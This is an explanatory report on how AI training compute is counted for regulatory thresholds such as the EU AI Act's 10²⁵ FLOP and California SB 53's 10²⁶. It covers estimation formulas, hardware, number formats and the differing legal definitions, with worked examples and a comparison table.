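# Measuring Effective Compute Across Different Hardware for Regulatory Reporting

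## How a training run is turned into a number

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers now commonly use it to decide which AI developers have duties such as notifying a regulator, testing a model for dangerous abilities or publishing safety information. These duties begin once a model's training exceeds a number of operations set in law, called the reporting threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the National Law Review.

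A developer calculates this number from what it knows about the model or the chips, rather than measuring it directly. The same training job can run on fast or slow chips, at high or low numerical precision, and with little or a lot of idle time. The 10²⁵ threshold doesn't specify whether any of these differences should change the figure reported to a regulator.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

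Regulators care about harm, but nobody can measure the harm a model might do before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, treats every useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. Training compute is much closer to the latter.

The operation count's biggest advantage is probably that a developer can forecast it before training begins, because by then the developer has settled the model's size and the amount of data and has booked the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run starts that the model will pass a threshold. EU law relies on such forecasts by requiring a provider to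 notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the limit, even if training has not finished. A test score could not support this duty, because a model cannot be tested before it has been trained.

Operations also cost money, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms. In the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the bill's author described the companies above 10²⁶ operations as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Each operation gets cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold reaches smaller and smaller budgets. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ could burden small developers, at a time when leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

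The connection between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and training compute to how well it predicts text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the prediction error, or loss, fell as a power of the compute used, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowered the loss by about 11 per cent, as long as the developer split the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data.

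Loss is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities, though. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, where early models scored close to zero on a benchmark of simple arithmetic and performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. Erben and colleagues add that compute correlates only weakly with average scores over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Newer models also do not always use more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

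For these reasons, even defenders of thresholds give them a limited role. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the Joint Research Centre study, makes a thorough case for compute but recommends it only as a first filter. Passing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention, and closer evaluation should then decide what safety measures it needs. The filter also leaves out inference, the computation that a finished model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing regimes and found that every one ties its duties to training compute and none to inference. A crude filter can still be useful, but it has to give the same answer whoever applies it, and that depends on how training compute is calculated.

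### Operations, speeds and number formats

The basic unit is the operation, a single multiplication or addition. It is usually called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, because computers mostly store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation.

Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which means repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call each of these steps a multiply-accumulate. Chips usually carry it out as a single instruction, and some software tools count it as one operation, but chip makers generally count it as two in their specifications. Epoch AI's guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also counts two, as do the formulas below. A developer who counts one where the regulator expects two will report half the expected figure.

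FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip with a speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ operations. The calculation assumes that the chip is never idle, which is not true of any real chip.

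The 312 trillion is a peak throughput, the most operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform in a given number format. A number format fixes how many bits represent each number and how they divide between range and precision. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers are coarser, but a chip can get through more of them at once, and Erben and colleagues put the gain at roughly a doubling of speed each time the length halves. So one chip has several peaks. NVIDIA's H100 reaches close to 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. (What the coarser numbers do to the quality of the model is a dispute of its own.)

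Developers often combine number formats in one run, which is known as mixed-precision training. They might use 8-bit numbers for the large matrix multiplications and 32-bit numbers for a few numerically sensitive steps. Because the matrix multiplications make up nearly all the work, their format determines which peak throughput to use in the calculation. If a developer changes that format partway through the run, the calculation needs a separate peak for each part.

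Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a run achieves. It falls below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory, for results from other chips and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which number format the peak refers to. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second is at 60 per cent of a 16-bit peak of 1,000 trillion, but at 30 per cent of an 8-bit peak of 2,000 trillion.

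### Counting from the model

One way to estimate training compute requires no information about the chips. It starts from the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text).

A very small layer of a model might have three inputs and two outputs. Each input connects to each output through one parameter, so the layer has six parameters. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter multiplies an input and the product goes into a sum. That makes six multiplications and six additions per token, or two operations per parameter.

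In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on the layer's inputs. It uses the result for the inputs to continue to the previous layer, which produced them. Each of the two calculations takes one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter, or 24 for the small layer. Adding the 12 from the forward pass gives 36, or six operations for each of the six parameters.

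The rest is multiplication:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Updating the parameters adds almost nothing to the total, since the computer does it only once for each large batch of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used this rule in 2020, and the European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, offers it to companies as an approximation for large language models.

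The word "active" accounts for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas dense models use all of them. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token has the same compute count as a 100-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same text.

The rule leaves out part of the work. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and a transformer relies on attention, a mechanism that compares each token with the earlier tokens in its context. These comparisons multiply tokens by tokens and involve no parameters, so a count based on parameters misses them. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for writing code, derives the missing amount: for each token, 6 × context length × width × number of layers, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. A standard transformer has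 about 12 × layers × width² parameters. Dividing one by the other, attention adds a fraction of

**context length ÷ (12 × width)**

to the basic count. Usually this is small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple rule, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 per cent.

Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term because the width of their models was much larger than a twelfth of the context length. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines repeats this condition but, apparently by mistake, replaces the width with the number of *parameters*. Any language model with billions of parameters meets that condition, even one with a context long enough for attention to account for most of the compute.

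### Counting from the chips

The alternative starts from the machines. Peak throughput times utilisation gives the speed that a chip actually reached. Multiply by the length of the run in seconds, and then by the number of chips:

**training compute = chips × seconds × peak throughput × utilisation**

The number of chips and the time they run are often combined into chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one accelerator chip in use for one hour. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds, by 989 trillion operations per second and by an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent gives about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Epoch AI's guide suggests 30 per cent for large language models when the true figure is unknown, which would lower the total to 4 × 10²³.

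A chip-based estimate counts all the work the chips did, including unusual training steps that the rule of six would miss, but it cannot separate different kinds of work that ran on the same chips. An estimate based on the model can separate them, but it reveals the model's size and the amount of data, which many developers keep confidential.

The chip-based and model-based methods can rely on the same inputs. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens the cluster processes per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the cluster's peak operations per second. When that utilisation is used in the chip-based formula, the peak cancels, leaving the model-based estimate. Comparing the two results is therefore a useful check only when their inputs come from different sources.

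Erben and colleagues report that the methods typically agree to within a factor of two even when outsiders have had to guess some of the inputs. Heim and Koessler think the exact details of the method are not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI has since put the growth at roughly fivefold. At those rates, a factor of two amounts to five or six months of growth, which makes little difference to a chart of long-run trends. It can matter more for a legal duty, which either applies to a model or doesn't. The Commission allows an error of up to 30 per cent in the reported estimate, and for a run near the threshold, even that smaller error can leave it unclear whether the duty applies.

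### One run on three sets of chips

An invented training run makes this concrete. In the example run, a developer trains a dense model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, with contexts short enough for attention to be negligible. The count is

**6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations**

That is 10 per cent below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of California's.

Counting attention can move a training run from ten per cent below 10²⁵ to above it. Suppose a model has 80 layers and a width of 10,240, which makes about 100 billion parameters, and the simple rule gives 9 × 10²⁴ for its training run whatever the context length. If the developer trained it throughout on contexts of 8,192 tokens, attention would add roughly 7 per cent and the full count would be 9.6 × 10²⁴. With contexts of 16,384 tokens and the same total number of training tokens, attention would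 add 13 per cent and the full count would pass 10²⁵.

Keeping the contexts short, and so the count at 9 × 10²⁴, the developer could train the model in any of these ways (a TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second):

| Version | Number format | Peak per chip | Utilisation | Speed reached | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16-bit | 1,000 TFLOP/s | 40% | 400 TFLOP/s | 6.25 million | 26 days |
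| B | 8-bit | 2,000 TFLOP/s | 30% | 600 TFLOP/s | 4.17 million | 17 days |
| C | 16-bit | 400 TFLOP/s | 25% | 100 TFLOP/s | 25 million | 104 days |

The chip-hours come from rearranging the chip-based formula. In version A, each chip performs 40 per cent of 1,000 trillion operations per second, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Dividing the total of 9 × 10²⁴ operations by that rate gives 2.25 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 6.25 million chip-hours.

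Version B uses the same chips with 8-bit numbers. The peak speed doubles but utilisation drops, so the developer saves a third of the chip-hours rather than the half one might expect from the specification sheet. Version C uses slower chips at lower utilisation, as can happen when developers lack access to the fastest hardware. Some very large sites run on domestic alternatives to NVIDIA's chips. For example, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own Ascend chips.

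An official converting these rows back into operations can easily use the wrong peak. Combining version B's chip-hours and 30 per cent utilisation with the chip's 16-bit peak gives 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the real figure. Combining version A's chip-hours and 40 per cent utilisation with the 8-bit peak gives 1.8 × 10²⁵, so a developer who stayed under the EU threshold appears to have breached it.

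With the right inputs, all three versions have the same raw count, which is the total number of operations, each counted once regardless of format or chip. Their chip-hours differ by a factor of six. The raw count gives an 8-bit multiplication the same weight as a 16-bit one, which some would dispute, and checking it requires either the model's details or a trustworthy utilisation figure. Chip-hours are easier to compare with a cloud provider's invoice, but version C would cross a chip-hour threshold long before version B, even though both produce a model of the same size trained on the same text. Whoever drafts a reporting form has to decide whether to ask for operations, chip-hours, or an adjusted figure that puts different chips and formats on one scale.

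## What existing rules count as an operation

The AI laws that rely on training compute set their thresholds as a number of operations. None of the thresholds in force in December 2026 weights operations by number format or chip, so each applies to something close to the raw count. Jurisdictions differ widely in how much they leave to the developer's judgement. The EU has published estimation methods and an error margin, while California and South Korea provide little beyond the threshold. The most careful definitions of an operation come from two US federal documents that no developer has to follow, because one never became a final rule and the government abandoned the other before companies had to comply.

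### The European Union

Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ for the computation used in training, "measured in floating point operations". Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

The EU AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation includes "assignment", which is unusual. In programming, an assignment stores a value under a name. Engineers leave assignments out when they calculate training compute, because including them would make the total depend on how somebody wrote the software. The formulas in the European Commission's guidelines also cover only arithmetic.

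Under paragraph 125 of the guidelines, providers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", whichever estimation method they use. Versions A and B of the example run therefore both count as 9 × 10²⁴ operations, although one uses 16-bit numbers and the other 8-bit.

The Commission describes the guidelines containing this rule as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation would be relying on the Court to reject the Commission's interpretation.

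The guidelines don't mention multiply-accumulates, but the formula of six operations per parameter per token shows that each one counts as two operations, because the total would not otherwise be six.

The rules are less clear about sparsity. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern, usually two in every four numbers. Chip makers often advertise a peak throughput that assumes this feature, which is double the ordinary peak. NVIDIA's specification sheet for the H100 lists about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, which implies 989 trillion without it. The Commission tells providers to use the "peak theoretical performance" of their chips but does not specify which peak it means. Its worked examples use 300 trillion for an A100 and 989 trillion for an H100. These are roughly the 16-bit figures without sparsity, so a provider can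 infer that the ordinary peak is intended. Using the sparse peak by mistake doubles the estimate, as does using the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run.

The Commission also uses this count at a much lower threshold, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose compute because a single number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data. Neither threshold is conclusive. In the Commission's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk based on other criteria.

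### A 30 per cent margin around the threshold

Providers may choose any estimation method. Paragraph 123 of the guidelines requires the figure to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

Because the margin is a share of the *reported* figure, a report of *R* operations can stand for any true value between 0.7*R* and 1.3*R*. For the example run, that gives

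**0.7 × 9 × 10²⁴ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 9 × 10²⁴ = 1.17 × 10²⁵**

The developer reports a number 10 per cent below the threshold, but the true value may be 17 per cent above it. The true value may exceed the threshold for any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and may fall below it for any report between 10²⁵ and about 1.4 × 10²⁵.

Under Article 51(2), the presumption depends on the computation actually used. The guidelines are non-binding, so their margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵. A provider could therefore follow the guidelines on estimation exactly and still have a model that legally poses systemic risk. The annex on training compute doesn't specify which end of the range to compare with the threshold.

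Read literally, paragraph 123 also lets a provider report a lower figure than the one it believes, because it asks for an estimate within 30 per cent and not for the provider's *best* estimate. For example, a provider that believes its model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could report 9 × 10²⁴, since the first figure is 22 per cent above the second and so within the margin. The Commission almost certainly did not intend this. It explains that the margin exists because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for instance before training has finished, and a provider that already believes it has passed 10²⁵ does not have that difficulty.

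That explanation also suggests that the margin should matter less once the run is finished. Before the run, a developer may not know how many tokens it will use. Afterwards, it knows the exact number of parameters and tokens, and for a model like the one in the example it can calculate the compute, including attention, to within a few per cent. An official who receives a figure of 9 × 10²⁴ would do well to ask when the developer made the estimate and what it left out.

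The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends a stricter standard for one part of the error. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute says developers may ignore small items, such as the operations that add biases, if these approximations together change the total by less than 5 per cent. If omissions of that size were the only error in the example run, the true count would be at most about 9.5 × 10²⁴ and the model would stay below the threshold.

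### Amendments and enforcement since August 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the AI Act but apparently did not change what counts as an operation. It changes the Act's list of definitions only to revise "safety component" and add categories of smaller companies, leaving the definition of a floating-point operation as it was. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the main changes as new deadlines, a clearer division of work between supervisors and extra measures for legal clarity. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold of 10²⁵ as in force.

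Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the compute threshold through secondary legislation as algorithms and hardware improve. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) relays a report by the news service MLex that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the Commission's guidelines on the scope of general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. This is probably an error rather than a sign of a new edition, since the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025 and 18 July 2026 was a Saturday.

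A wrong count can now lead to a fine. Providers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 101 of the Act allows fines for neglected duties and for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

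The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special obligations, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is general-purpose AI). A provider's count of operations can therefore affect which questions it has to answer.

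The Commission so far seems to have worried more about safety incidents than about how operations are counted. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in the autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about how many incidents had happened, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. Without a way to verify those claims, an explicit rule for counting operations wouldn't help.

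### Three federal attempts in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required reports on models trained with a "quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", a phrase state lawmakers have since copied. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. "Computing power" usually means a speed, but the threshold is a number of operations, so it must refer to a total. The order explicitly covered integer operations, which the EU's definition does not. It had no rule on number format, multiply-accumulates or error.

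To implement the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would have required companies to notify the Bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. The proposal also covered large computing clusters, and the Bureau expected it to affect no more than 15 companies.

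The proposal replaced the order's phrase for the unit with "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", where the "e.g." leaves room for other kinds of operation. The Bureau added in a note, citing industry convention, that one multiply-accumulate, a computation of the form D = A × B + C, counts as two operations.

The proposal also includes the words "without sparsity", but only in the separate threshold for the speed of computing clusters. The Bureau evidently knew that advertised peaks could be double the ordinary ones, but it left this point out of the threshold for training runs. It also offered no error margin, even though it wanted forecasts up to six months ahead. The Commission gives the need to forecast as a reason for its 30 per cent margin.

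The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a third text, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before Biden left office. It created an export-control category, ECCN 4E091, for the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and would have required a licence to send them abroad. Its definition of an operation is the fullest in any of these documents. Developers were to count the mathematical operations needed for every step of training, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations".

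The Bureau's regulation follows the definition with a worked example for a single layer. The Bureau counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations and arrives at the rule of six.

The phrase about implementation and hardware seems to mean that a developer should count the mathematics the model calls for, regardless of how the chip performs it. On that reading, number format does not affect the count, and a multiplication that a sparse chip skips would probably still count. The Bureau did not state either consequence, and an exporter could have argued that an operation the chip never performs is not "required" for training.

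None of the three texts applies today. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized its reporting rule, which removed the instruction behind the proposal. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the export rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) as defunct. The federal cutoff of 10²⁵ that David Sacks criticised in November 2026 was only a proposal.

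### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and takes its threshold and unit almost word for word from Biden's order. The Act has no provision on number format, multiply-accumulates, sparsity or error. It also does not require developers to file the count with the state. Each developer determines for itself whether it is above the threshold and, if so, must comply with the Act's duties.

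The legislature expected the definition to become outdated. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it. Under the Act, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. This process could lead to a rule on number format, although the department can only recommend one.

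The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, used Commerce's phrase, "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". As a second condition, the compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

That condition would have made coverage depend on the hardware again. Suppose a developer enlarges the example run until it just passes 10²⁶ operations. Version A then needs about 69 million chip-hours and version B about 46 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, version A costs $139 million and falls under the Act, while version B costs $93 million and does not, even though both have the same raw count.

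Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended Act drops the cost condition and uses California's wording. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations or more, ten times the level in the EU's AI Act. Compute alone does not trigger the safety duties, because the decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Since the unit is the floating-point operation, the decree, like the EU's Act, leaves it unclear whether integer operations count.

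China's main rules on generative AI do not use a compute threshold. The interim measures of 2023 apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and their stricter duties depend on whether a service can shape public opinion. A Chinese developer may need a figure for training compute to sell in Europe, but not to comply with those measures.

The table sets the texts side by side. "Not stated" means that the threshold has no accompanying rule on the point.

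| Rule | Threshold and unit | Number format | Multiply-accumulate | Sparsity | Permitted error | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | All count equally | Two, by implication from the formula | Not stated; examples use peaks without it | 30% of the reported estimate | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
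| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Commerce reporting proposal | More than 10²⁶ "computational operations" | Not stated | Two | Excluded for cluster speed only | Not stated | Never made final |
| US export control ECCN 4E091 | 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations | Irrelevant, on the likeliest reading | Two | Not stated | Not stated | Defunct |
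| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | 10²⁶ or more floating-point operations, plus other conditions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In force since January 2026; fines suspended |

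### How the wording applies to low-precision models

Where a law has no rule on number format, the most natural reading is still that all operations count equally, whatever their format. A statute that sets a single total and provides no conversion between formats gives a developer no basis for weighting them. American officials could also write a weighted measure when they wanted one. The rule that created ECCN 4E091 rates chips by Total Processing Performance, which accounts for the bit length of the numbers, but it counts a model's training operations without that adjustment.

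Industry practice supports the same reading. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers count every numerical operation equally regardless of precision, including both floating-point and integer operations. A court would probably find this persuasive evidence of what developers ordinarily mean by an operation. The recommendation is also not obviously self-serving, because the Forum's own members could report less compute if operations at low precision counted for less.

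When a model is trained in 8-bit floating point (FP8), its operations fall within every definition in the table, because FP8 numbers are floating-point numbers, though low-precision ones. These operations count in full in the EU under paragraph 125, and in California because nothing in the Act allows a partial count.

Integer operations are harder to classify. An 8-bit integer has no exponent and can represent only whole numbers, but developers can do much of the matrix multiplication in integers and convert the results back with scale factors. These operations clearly count in California. In the EU, Article 3(67) covers operations "involving floating-point numbers", and multiplying two integers does not obviously involve any. Paragraph 125 starts with "all operations", which would help the Commission argue that integer operations count, but it then refers only to floating-point precision.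 On the narrowest reading, a developer could perform 10²⁶ operations, nearly all of them on integers, and report almost none of them.

A reading of the Act that excludes integer operations would probably fail. The Act describes floating-point numbers as integers of fixed precision scaled by an exponent. An 8-bit integer stored with a power-of-two scale factor fits this description quite well, even if a whole block of numbers shares the factor. A loophole that depends on how a chip stores its numbers would also conflict with the threshold's purpose. And the Commission could avoid the argument by designating the model on other grounds. It is safest for developers to include integer operations everywhere.

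Including integers raises two smaller questions. The first is whether "integer or floating-point operations" means that the two types should be added together. If a mixed-precision run takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations of each type, neither type alone exceeds 10²⁶, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. They should surely be added, since the clause measures one quantity of computing power. The second is whether to count the integer operations that computers constantly use for housekeeping, such as keeping track of positions in memory. Nobody includes these in training compute, but only ECCN 4E091 had wording that clearly excluded them, because it tied the count to the layers of the model.

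The wording is hardest to apply to 1-bit models, in which each parameter is either −1 or +1. Microsoft researchers published one such language model, BitNet, in 2023. Multiplying a number by −1 or +1 only flips or keeps its sign, so a chip designed for these models can add or subtract instead of multiplying.

If flipping a sign doesn't count as an operation, the forward pass takes one operation per parameter instead of two. In the backward pass, sending the error to the previous layer also uses the 1-bit parameters, so it takes one operation too. Computing the change to each parameter still takes two, a multiplication and an addition, because the developer keeps a more precise copy of the parameters for training. The total is four operations per parameter per token instead of six.

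This way of counting cuts the example run from 9 × 10²⁴ operations to 6 × 10²⁴. It would cut a larger run from a conventional count of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁵, which would put it outside the California Act. If the inputs are also single bits, a chip can compare 64 pairs with one logical instruction and count the matches with a second. The conventional count for that part of the forward pass is 128 operations, while a count of instructions gives two, and it is debatable whether a logical comparison is an "integer operation" at all.

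A provider in the EU that applies the Commission's formula would multiply by six, so the question would not arise. The definition in ECCN 4E091 supports the same result because it counts mathematical steps regardless of how a machine carries them out. California's Act has neither a formula nor such a definition, so a developer of a 1-bit model near 10²⁶ would have an argument for the lower figure that a developer of an 8-bit model would not.

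## Whether low-precision operations should count in full

An 8-bit operation takes about half as much chip time as a 16-bit one, but the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count it as a whole operation. The argument for doing so goes like this:

1. A compute threshold stands in for a model's capability, which nobody can test before training.
2. Capability depends on how many operations went into the model, far more than on how many bits each of them used.
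3. An 8-bit operation therefore adds about as much capability as a 16-bit one, and should count as one.

The EU's AI Act uses compute as a stand-in for capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But compute also tracks spending, and a lawmaker who cares mainly about spending has a reason to give cheap operations less weight, which the argument above does not address.

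The claim about bits needs the most evidence, but the Frontier Model Forum asserts it without data. Erben and colleagues say that if two models are each trained with 10²⁶ operations, the one using 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than the one using 16-bit numbers. That is probably right, but their comparison doesn't cover the 8-bit and 4-bit formats now in dispute.

### What runs in 8 or 4 bits

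A training run described as "8-bit" still uses many numbers longer than 8 bits. In each training step, a layer needs three large matrix multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model in which all three take 8-bit inputs.

The software keeps a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits and makes a temporary 8-bit copy for each multiplication. Because 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, the software first divides each group of values by a shared scale factor so that the largest value in the group just fits. The chip then multiplies pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products at higher precision.

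Addition needs more bits than multiplication because a long running total in a low-precision format loses small terms. DeepSeek found that NVIDIA's H800 chip kept only about 14 bits in these totals. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek addressed this by moving the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

Other parts of the step stay at 16 or 32 bits, including attention, normalisation, and the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The optimiser, which updates the parameters, works on the 32-bit master copy. It also keeps running averages of past updates, which DeepSeek stored in 16 bits.

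Training in 4 bits follows the same plan with more precautions. A 4-bit floating-point number can take only fifteen values, from −6 to 6. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, therefore gives every 16 values an 8-bit scale factor and adds a 32-bit one for the whole matrix. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) also recommends random rounding in the backward pass. For example, the two nearest values to 2.3 are 2 and 3, so the software rounds it to 2 about 70 per cent of the time and to 3 otherwise, and the errors cancel out on average. Even so, when NVIDIA put every layer into 4 bits, training diverged (the loss stopped falling and got worse). The company recommends keeping about 15 per cent of the layers, mostly the last ones, in a format with more bits.

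### How much quality the shorter numbers cost

DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method by training models of two sizes at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision on about a trillion tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the sizes as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The 8-bit loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit loss, which DeepSeek considers no larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

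*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier 8-bit training methods were too unstable to save money, and cites DeepSeek's need to write its own low-level software as confirmation. This is a fair warning to developers, but it matters less for how regulators should count operations, because an unstable run that the developer abandons leaves no model to regulate.

Loss falls so slowly with compute that even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute to close. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, closing a gap of 0.25 per cent would take about 5 per cent more compute. NVIDIA's experiments imply a somewhat higher figure. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in NVFP4 and in a rival 4-bit format, MXFP4, which uses coarser scale factors. The loss ended about 1.5 per cent above that of a 16-bit run with NVFP4 and about 2.5 per cent above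 it with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens, and so 36 per cent more compute, to close that one-point gap with NVFP4. This implies that closing a quarter-point gap would take about 8 per cent more compute.

An 8-bit operation done well is worth about 93 to 95 per cent of a 16-bit one. Since the Commission accepts errors of up to 30 per cent in the reported figure, counting it as a full operation seems reasonable.

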